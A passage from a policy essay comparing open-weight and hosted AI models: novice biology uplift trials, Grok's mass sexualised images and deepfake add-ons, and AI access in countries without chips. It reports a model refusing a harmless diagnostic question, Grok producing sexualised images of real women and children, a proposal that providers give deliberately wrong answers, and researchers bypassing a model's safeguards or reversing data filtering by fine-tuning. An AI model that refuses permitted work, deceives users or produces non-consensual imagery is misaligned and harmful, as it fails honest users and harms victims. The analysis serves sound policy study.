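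Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, which is still a large effect.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts without AI scored 31.0%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and some of the novices had experience testing language models, so these results don't show that AI gives an average person the abilities of a virologist.

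The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On general molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues think the participants used the models badly, partly by trusting them too little. In other tests, the problem would be trusting them too much, and a novice has no good way of knowing whether to trust a model more or less.

AI did not help on one long virology task, for which the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. This suggests that much of AI's value came from finding the right material, though the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

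### From a correct answer to a working experiment

A written question contains the facts that an expert thought relevant, but in a laboratory a novice has to notice those facts and describe them to the model. Medicine has the same problem. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports a trial with nearly 1,300 people in which models that do very well on medical exams did not help the public make better decisions about their symptoms. The participants often didn't know what they needed to tell the model.

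Newer models also need help with judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose correctly. A novice, unlike an experienced biologist, usually can't give such hints.

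Laboratory projects also consist of many successive steps. If a project has three steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, she completes all three about one time in eight. If AI raises her chance at each step to 60%, she completes all three about one time in five. So a small improvement at each step can matter over a whole project, but it is hard to detect in a trial where few participants finish.

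Biologists disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from skills that people can't learn from text. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly next to someone who knows how. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to measure a liquid properly with a pipette. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience to keep it safe.

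The bench trial gives each side some support. Most participants failed the harder tasks, but more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult for the same reasons Olvera gives.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's notebooks on assembling DNA, and their findings weaken the case that poor manual technique was the main problem. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested several wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

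By this count, 31 people failed with a plan that could not have worked and 17 failed with one that could. Some of the 31 would presumably have failed even with a workable plan, but 12 of the 29 people who had one succeeded, which is a decent rate for beginners. The models had often given the novices wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters a good deal for novices.

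### Waiting for a trial with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year, according to METR (2026), so the models it tested were out of date when the results came out.

Developers can test a model by itself much faster than they can run a trial with novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent new computational biology methods and run a simulated laboratory. None of these tests involves a novice. The developer Reflection did run a written trial with 20 people for its open-weight model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial compared two open-weight models and included no bench work, and Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early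 stage.

The same report gives biology scores for 13 open-weight models, all of which scored between 48.3% and 61% on the test about human pathogens. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the closed models of 2025 averaged 41.1% on their own on a test of the same name, though the questions may have changed since. One of the 13 was the larger gpt-oss, which fits on a single workstation GPU. The written knowledge that helped the novices in 2025 can therefore probably be downloaded now, at least in the form of answers to exam questions.

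Experts have predicted poorly how much such knowledge helps people in a laboratory. Forecasters whom Active Site consulted expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the central tasks. They also don't expect real danger to rise in proportion to success in a trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

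### The same novices with the weights

Giving Active Site's participants the weights of the same models would probably have changed very little, because they would have read the same answers and made the same mistakes using them. The models in the trial already ran without the companies' safety filters, and nobody had a reason to close an account because the tasks were harmless.

The participants would also have paid far more to run a downloaded model. The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost at most $21 at the $15 per million that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3's output. Renting a server that can hold K3 for the 156 hours of sessions would cost about $11,900. OpenAI and Anthropic also released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and the participants could use them immediately, while someone with a downloaded file would have kept the older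 model and its errors.

Safeguards matter more outside the trial than in it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, so this doesn't show that participants found the safeguards easy to get round, but it suggests that removing them in 2025 would have added little for the study's questions.

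Some closed models have since become stricter, sometimes about harmless work too. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a question about a technique for diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both answered, and a molecular biologist graded each answer at 85%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. This is one question with one grader, but a student who keeps meeting such refusals has a good reason to switch to an open-weight model. She can use a hosted copy, as the researcher did, instead of downloading the model.

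For a novice who means harm, having the weights would mainly remove the risk that the provider interrupts the project. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance each week of noticing a dangerous project. Over six months, it would have about a 74% chance of noticing. If the novice ran the model on a private machine, the provider could not notice, though suppliers, neighbours or the police still might. The novice would still have to do the laboratory work, and the model would give no more help with it than the hosted version.

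Zhang and colleagues suggest that a provider might deter a dangerous user better by giving plausible but wrong answers than by refusing, because a refused user knows to look elsewhere. The provider could not do this if the user controlled the weights. Wrong answers would also affect honest users, as would the degraded answers proposed for suspected distillers.

### Evo 2 and other specialised models

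Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute and its partners, can't explain its output the way a chatbot can. It works much like a language model, but its developers trained it on genomes instead of text, so it predicts and produces DNA sequences. It can also score how likely a change in a sequence is to matter. One version has 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, so a keen amateur could get the hardware to run it.

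If a novice gets a model like Evo running and asks for a sequence, she receives thousands of letters and cannot tell whether they would do anything in a living cell. A specialist could compare the model's sequences with known genes, discard the implausible ones and test the rest. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute did this with Evo models, and that 16 of the resulting designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. The weights were very useful to them because they had a laboratory and the skill to judge the designs.

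As a precaution before publishing Evo 2's weights, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes people, animals and plants) from its training data. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, similarly left a large set of viral proteins out of its open version. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 was poor at predicting how changes would affect viruses that infect humans.

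The precaution isn't permanent, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. In a study led by Black, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from the excluded group. The model became better at predicting other human-infecting viruses it had not seen in either round of training, so it had learned something general rather than just memorising the new examples.

Better prediction is still far from a working design. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had not filtered its training data. The fine-tuning result therefore shows that some ability came back, but not what share of it. Filtering has resisted hostile fine-tuning fairly well in ordinary language models, but it may or may not do so here.

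The filter would hold a novice back less than the work of finding suitable sequences, training the model and judging the result. A skilled group could find the sequences, train the model and publish the new weights, as people do with uncensored chatbots. The novice would still have to judge and test the sequences that the model generates.

General-purpose models may take over more of the engineering. Some developers withhold the code or weights of specialised biological tools to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents recreated some of these tools from public information, so keeping the code secret isn't enough to control who has them. Open-weight models may be less able to do this. In one set of results in *ReproBAIT* (2026), the paper behind AISI's summary, the open-weight model Kimi K3 tried six times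 to rebuild a design tool, three times from an abstract and three from a full paper. All six attempts scored zero for the quality of the designs.

### Outliers and long projects

The trials measured average performance, but the greatest danger may come from a very unusual person. Nine of Active Site's 153 novices completed all three central tasks, five of them without AI. If one person in a thousand had exceptional talent for this work, a group of 77 would have a 7% chance of including at least one. Even if it did, that person's success would barely change the group's average.

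The trial's eight weeks of half-days also add up to only about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined person could carry on for a year. With more time, AI might have mattered more, because the AI group was ahead at most of the intermediate steps, or less, because the internet group might have caught up. In other ways the trial was easier than real life, since Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine their separate tasks into one project.

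No published trial has randomly assigned novices to a closed or an open-weight model and compared their laboratory work. Active Site's trial blocked all models except those from three chosen companies. A trial comparing the two types of model would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. At Active Site's cost per participant, it would cost about $11 million.

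## Sexualised images: Grok and open image models

Anyone can tell whether a picture looks like the person it is supposed to show, whereas a beginner in a laboratory often can't tell whether a model's advice is right. Good image models also run on ordinary gaming computers. People with little money and no training who want to make a sexualised picture of a woman without her consent can therefore choose between output access and weight access. The two differ in reach (how many people can easily use the tool) and in persistence (how long it stays available after someone tries to remove it).

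### Nine days on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In December 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. Late that month, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

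There are three other estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexual. AI Forensics, which investigates AI products, published its sample in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the highest figure, which The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), counted one day's output for Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

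| Estimate by | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, up to early January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours of posts in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or 3 million of 4.6 million |

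Given their different definitions, the estimates agree fairly well. The *Times* counted only images of women and tried to be conservative, while CCDH also counted images of men and children, and of anyone in underwear or swimwear. At Oh's rate, Grok would have produced about 1.4 million images in nine days.

None of these figures counts victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented, and CCDH's definition would include Musk's picture of himself. CCDH also estimated, from 101 images in its sample, that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging ages from pictures adds further error.

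But the scale was new. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. At the rate Oh reported, Grok made that many images in under six and a half hours. A bikini picture is usually milder than a pornographic video, but Grok's users didn't have to find a specialist forum, and some of the women they targeted were ordinary users of the same network.

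### What X changed

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), X barred everyone from asking the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

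X could change the product for every user at once, but it imposed the first limit eight days after Musk's post. On 6 January its head of product had announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Hughes and colleagues note that xAI had also promoted the image generator as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. A provider's control over a model does little to help the people in the pictures until the provider uses it, and X could not recall images that users had already saved.

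Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. On 19 January Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) still described American intervention as limited. The outcry also led to a European ban, which began to apply in December.

### A small file for each person

Someone who doesn't want to depend on X can download an open-weight image model. A developer trains such a model by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text.

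The model can draw a convincing stranger this way but may not know what a particular woman looks like. An add-on file supplies her likeness. Most of these files use low-rank adaptation, the cheap kind of fine-tuning described earlier for language models. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, and the add-on contains a correction to some of them:

adapted table = original table + (B × A)

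Here B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If the original table is 3,000 by 3,000, B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, then the original holds 9 million numbers, while B and A together hold 96,000, about 1% as many. Training changes only B and A, so the finished file is small and easy to copy, but it works only with the base model. Artists use the same technique to teach a model a drawing style.

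*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that an add-on that makes an image model depict a particular person could be made with as few as 20 photos, 15 minutes and 24 GB of graphics memory. Kimi K3's download is 65 times the size of that memory. A good gaming computer can therefore run and alter an image model's weights, but it can't do either with K3's.

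A small model is also less of a handicap for making fake photos than for hacking. A hacker nearly always benefits from a more capable language model, but a fake photo only has to look real, and once it does, a better model adds little. It therefore hardly matters for this purpose if open models are a few months behind hosted ones.

### Fifteen million downloads

Hawkins and colleagues searched a popular website for sharing image models and found 34,439 models that their makers had labelled as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were small add-ons like those described above. Of the 2,083 deepfake models the researchers examined more closely on two platforms, 96% depicted women.

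The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Not every model was meant for sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but they had a reason to leave such tags off because the site banned sexual depictions of real people. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not say how people used the files.

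Only 2,804 people had uploaded these models, and one of them uploaded 975. The models had been downloaded more than 5,000 times per uploader. As with uncensored language models, a few skilled people supplied many others. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site, where tips for all the deepfake models came to about $1,500, or four cents a model. Better base models mattered more. After one came out in August 2024, uploads of deepfake models jumped, and by December 44% of the new add-ons for it in the researchers' sample depicted real people.

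The downloads averaged about 19,000 a day over the whole period. The *Times* estimate is that Grok made 200,000 sexualised images of women a day at its peak. If each download led to ten such images, the files would have roughly matched Grok's peak daily output for two years. Nobody knows how many images each download led to, and the number could be far lower for files that people tried once and forgot, but it would not have to be large for the downloaded files to produce more images than Grok in the end.

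### After the website banned them

In May 2025 the website announced that it would remove all models of real, identifiable people. This would cover every model in the Oxford count, according to an amendment to the institute's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that payment companies had pressed the site to act.

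Users who had kept copies of the models worked together to archive them, uploading more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. That equals about one in seven of the models in the Oxford count, and it includes only the copies that people made public again. The ban still reduced the files' reach, because casual users could no longer find them where they usually looked.

### Why some offenders prefer weights

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to have it removed, reports a steep rise in AI-generated material. Its analysts counted 3,443 AI-generated videos for 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to *Harm without limits* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they assessed 6,310 still images as illegal, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is 2.8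 times the 2025 monthly rate.

AI-generated images remain a small share of the abuse imagery the IWF handles. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and its analysts can't see what people keep on their own machines or share through encrypted channels, so its figures are a poor guide to the total.

Offenders in the forums the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) monitors prefer open models they can run themselves. They tend to avoid hosted services, including Grok, because a company might trace them. One offender claimed in January to have used Grok for a set of images, three of which were illegal in Britain, but the IWF couldn't verify which model had made the set.

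Most cybercriminals seem to prefer hosted models, which do their work better, and a fraudster who loses an account can buy another. People who make abuse imagery, by contrast, can go to prison if they are reported, and a model run on their own computer is good enough, so avoiding supervision matters more to them than convenience.

Lasting copies also prolong the harm to people whose images offenders used for training. The IWF has found free add-ons trained on pictures of a woman in her twenties whose abuser photographed her as a small child. Removing one copy doesn't remove the others, and people can use each one to make new images of her.

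### Apps for people with no skill

Many people who misuse image models never handle model weights. A "nudify" app or website takes an ordinary photo and returns a fake nude. Its operator sets up the model and supplies the chips, so the customer gets only the outputs and needs no more skill than Grok's users did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that a similar supply chain built on open-weight video models has tens of developers, thousands of people who modify the models, hundreds of applications and millions of users.

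Some of those users are children. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of such apps, and 11 boys were involved in making or spreading the images. In a British survey cited by the IWF, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken offline, has already received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked or altered in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

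Free demonstration pages can serve the same purpose. Hugging Face lets developers host web pages where visitors can try a model. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics audited the most popular image tools there and set up its own. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the tools it audited showed any sign of moderation. A free tool without filters will attract people whom other services refuse, so the share of such requests is probably lower elsewhere.

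Seven of nine image editors in an investigation produced fake nudes without any attempt to get round a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Two days after the findings came out, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face how it had reviewed such tools before they went public. Hugging Face can close the tools' pages, as X could restrict Grok, but anyone who has the models' weights can offer the same tools on another site.

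### What the bans can reach

The European ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an amendment to the EU's AI Act. It covers AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such output (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

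Such fines give a company like xAI a strong reason to act sooner, but they are less of a threat to an anonymous website operator outside Europe. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still available, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint regulators to enforce the Act, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge whether the law works.

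Regulators may do better by targeting the companies that bring customers to the apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading through their services. An app that disappears from stores and search results loses most of the people who wouldn't know how to run a model themselves, even though its operator keeps the weights.

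Britain has also made it illegal to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one is punishable by up to five years in prison. This lets the police act against someone for the model alone, though they still have to find that person.

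## Countries without AI chips

Most countries have no commercial data centre with the chips to run a large language model, though a good gaming computer can run an image model. In 2024 Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins looked for such chips in the public clouds, where anyone can rent computers by the hour. They called countries with chips good enough to train advanced models the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and those with neither the "Compute Desert". According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), they found cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) in 39 countries, and AI chips in 30 of those. The United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

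ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a newer count of 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, or about one country in six. Twenty-four of these countries have chips for training. The newer count seems to include smaller European cloud companies, so part of the increase may come from a wider search. Both counts leave out chips that aren't rented to the public, so a university or an army in the Compute Desert may own a few. A firm there can also rent chips abroad if it has a good internet connection and can pay in dollars.

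High-income countries have 17% of the world's people, but in June 2025 they had 77% of its co-location data-centre capacity, which is space that data centres rent to other organisations. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries had 5% and low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to the World Bank. The capacity figures cover all servers, not just those with AI chips.

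Africa has more than 140 large data centres, most of them in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). African firms and researchers have mostly had to use cloud services in Europe or the United States. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, so even a hospital that buys its own AI server may not be able to keep it running all day.

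Low-income countries are short of internet access and digital skills as well as chips. Only 27% of their people use the internet, and fewer than 5% have basic digital skills, according to World Bank figures. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) attributes less than 1% of ChatGPT use to these countries. Someone who is offline can neither use a hosted model nor download one, although a ministry or charity with a connection can pass on a model's answers by text message or voice call.

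### What a ministry, a hospital and a university could do

Much of the AI that poorer countries use needs no AI chips. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly rely on predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things rather than writing text. A laptop, free software and local data are often enough to build such a system. The choice between outputs and weights matters mostly for language models, which a country without chips can use in four ways.

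| Arrangement | What the country has to supply | Who abroad can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model through an app or API | An internet connection, a way to pay, and somebody to connect the model to local systems | The provider or its government |
| Open-weight model on rented foreign chips | The same, plus engineers to install and run the model | The cloud company or its government, though the customer can take the weights elsewhere |
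| Small open-weight model on local computers | The computers, electricity and somebody to maintain them | Nobody, until a part needs replacing |
| Large open-weight model in a national data centre | Imported chips, steady power and permanent staff | Chip suppliers, who can refuse spare parts and replacements |

A ministry that wants to summarise reports or answer the public's questions can start using an API straight away. The price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024, according to the World Bank.

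A hospital has more reason to want the weights, because patient records may have to stay in the building and an offline model keeps working when the internet connection fails. But without AI chips, it has to choose a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Such a model might be good enough to draft referral letters from a doctor's notes, which the doctor then checks, but using it for diagnoses would be riskier.

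A university gains the most from combining the two. Its researchers need weights to examine a model's internals or train it further, but they can rent the chips for a few hours. At Nebius's rate for the H100, the final training run for s1, the reasoning model described earlier, would cost about $31. A university in the Compute Desert could afford this if it had people skilled enough to choose the examples, but it would have to keep renting chips to use a model of that size.

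### A farm advice line, three ways

There is little good evidence on how well such systems work in practice, though their costs are easier to estimate. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. It also judged that few AI health projects had been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use.

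Suppose an agriculture ministry expects farmers to text it a million questions a year. Each question is 1,000 tokens long, including instructions and notes on local crops. A strong model writes 2,000 tokens per question, including its reasoning, and a small model writes 300. The ministry can buy the strong model's answers at the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, buy a small model's answers from a host at $0.07 per million tokens, or run a small open-weight model on its own $16,000 workstation card.

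The table spreads the price of the card over four years. It assumes that an engineer costs $20,000 a year, that one is enough to connect a hosted model to the text-message system, and that the ministry needs two to keep its own machine running.

| Yearly cost | Strong model, foreign API | Small model, foreign host | Small model, ministry's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or hardware | $22,000 | $91 | $4,000 |
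| Engineers | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $42,000 | $20,091 | $44,000 |

Running a small model on its own machine would cost the ministry about as much as using a far stronger model through a foreign API, and more than twice as much as using a similar small model from a host. Most of that last difference comes from the second engineer. The estimates leave out electricity and the rest of the computer. They also leave out text-message charges and the agronomists who would write the notes and check the answers, which the ministry would need in all three cases.

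With ten times as many questions, the strong model would cost $220,000 a year. The ministry could probably handle that load by running a small model on a few more cards, which would be much cheaper if the answers were good enough. But the host's small model would still cost less than $1,000 a year, so a ministry without chips needs a reason other than price to run its own.

### Local languages

One such reason is that the available models may be poor at the country's languages. English speakers are 19% of the world's population, but 45% of web addresses and 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face are in English, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). Some Indian AI systems translate a user's question into English, get an answer and translate it back. The translation loses cultural nuance, adds errors and uses more computing power.

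A team with a model's weights can train it directly on text in the team's own language. A commercial provider has little reason to do this for a language whose speakers can't pay much. Lelapa AI, India's Sarvam AI and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence have published models that others can download and adapt.

But having the weights doesn't supply the training text that some languages lack. The World Bank warns that collecting and maintaining data for some languages may cost more than it is worth, and suggests that countries may do better with more widely spoken ones. A closed model trained on more text overall may also handle a language better than a small open one, as some of the hobbyists in Lee and colleagues' study found. A ministry should test both on real questions before paying for any training. It can reuse the test questions and answers when it changes models.

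### Keeping records in the country

Storing records in a local data centre protects them less than it seems to if a foreign company runs the centre. The World Bank points out that the company's home country may still be able to obtain the data under its own laws, for example in a serious criminal investigation.

Privacy is also a weaker reason to prefer weights when the data are not sensitive. A ministry that advises farmers on when to plant maize could send most of their questions to a model abroad after removing names and telephone numbers. It might still want a local model for handling drought relief applications, which contain identity numbers and bank details.

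### Nineteen days without Fable

A foreign government can quickly interrupt access to a model's outputs, as the US government did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small group could use. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

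The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from an open-weight family, so foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 partly because of a capability they could also get from Kimi K2.7.

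*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the 2026 order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The order restricted outputs, whereas the abandoned American rule of 2025 would have covered a closed model's weights but not its outputs.

Anthropic's other models stayed available during the suspension (Malay Mail, 2026), so a ministry whose software could switch models might have noticed little. The episode suggests that a supplier's government can act without warning, but it is weaker evidence that such a government is likely to cut a country off altogether. A government on bad terms with Washington has more reason to worry about a complete cutoff.

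Downloaded weights would keep working if a foreign API stopped. A ministry could use the API most of the time and keep a small open-weight model for emergencies. Storing the model costs almost nothing, but the ministry would need to install it beforehand and test that it can handle tasks such as reading the ministry's forms.

### Local weights, foreign chips

Weights provide much less independence when the model is large. The *World Development Report 2026* points out that running open models at scale requires either domestic data centres, which need chips that major powers control, or cloud services run by companies from those powers. A country that downloads Kimi K3 no longer depends on Moonshot to serve the model, but it needs at least eight of Nvidia's best chips or someone else's server to run it.

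Dependence on a foreign API is more urgent than dependence on foreign chips. A government that withdraws an API stops the service at once, but if it bans chip exports, the chips already installed keep running until they fail, which gives the country time to look for other suppliers. A country that runs model weights on a foreign cloud is somewhere in between, because it can move the weights to another cloud if it finds one with enough free chips.

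The World Bank's 2025 report warns that open models may demand technical resources a country lacks. This matters most in a ministry with only one good programmer, who may leave for a better-paid job when nobody else understands the system.

New open models may also become scarcer. The *World Development Report 2026*, citing Stanford's AI Index, says the open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. This does not prove that useful open models are becoming scarcer, since one excellent model is more useful than ten mediocre ones. But a country that builds its services on open weights depends on developers abroad continuing to publish them. Old weights are a bigger problem in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers will have newer models, than in teaching fractions.

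Some governments want to escape these problems by building their own data centres, models and even chips. The World Bank calls this a potential development trap. Each country that builds its own version of everything loses the savings of a large shared market, and smaller countries lose the most. Unlike a private developer, a government that has made a data centre a matter of national pride also can't move the project abroad when local people object. Residents of the Malaysian state of Johor, Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre hub, have already protested against the rapid construction.

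The World Bank recommends a middle course in which countries use several suppliers whose systems work together, adopt open models and bargain jointly. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, calls a similar approach "managed interdependence". Both are sensible for a country with the staff to compare suppliers. For a very poor country, the World Bank's evidence suggests that electricity, internet connections and training should come first, because they make every form of access more useful.

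### Would restricting weights make dependence worse?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models would harm countries without chips and might not make anyone safer. Such countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download a small one and adapt it on ordinary servers. If governments blocked this option without offering another, Gomes expects that people would use AI through unofficial channels, countries would depend more on foreign cloud services, and some users would move to providers outside Western rules.

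His evidence for the first result mostly concerns hardware and hosted services rather than model weights. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions when they want something badly enough, but not how much use would move underground if new weights became unavailable.

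The claim about dependence is stronger, at least for small models. If nobody published new ones, a hospital that can run a model on its own computer would have to choose between an ageing copy and a foreign API. For large models, the hospital would depend on a foreign host even if the weights were published, so restricting them would only reduce its choice of hosts and probably raise prices.

A restriction would also take effect slowly, because nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded. A single government could restrict only its own companies. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing weights while China did not, countries without chips could still download new models, but nearly all of the best ones would be Chinese.

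Gomes considers the objection that falling AI prices will solve the problem. He accepts that inference prices have fallen extremely fast, but replies that cheap APIs only replace dependence on hardware with dependence on a platform. That is true, but a country that can choose among twenty cheap platforms is in a much better position than one that has to accept a single supplier's terms.

Gomes's own proposal may create a new form of dependence. He wants to keep weights widely available and put controls in the chips that could prove what is being run, limit unapproved work and stop the chips from operating in the wrong place. Countries without a chip industry would have to import these chips, so whoever controlled the mechanism could switch off a model that those countries had downloaded to avoid such interference. Gomes suggests an international body with a role like that of the International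 Atomic Energy Agency. This might prevent the problem if the chip-making countries agreed to share control, but they currently have little reason to do so. Older chips without the mechanism would also remain in use for years.

### Scientists who moved from GPT to Qwen

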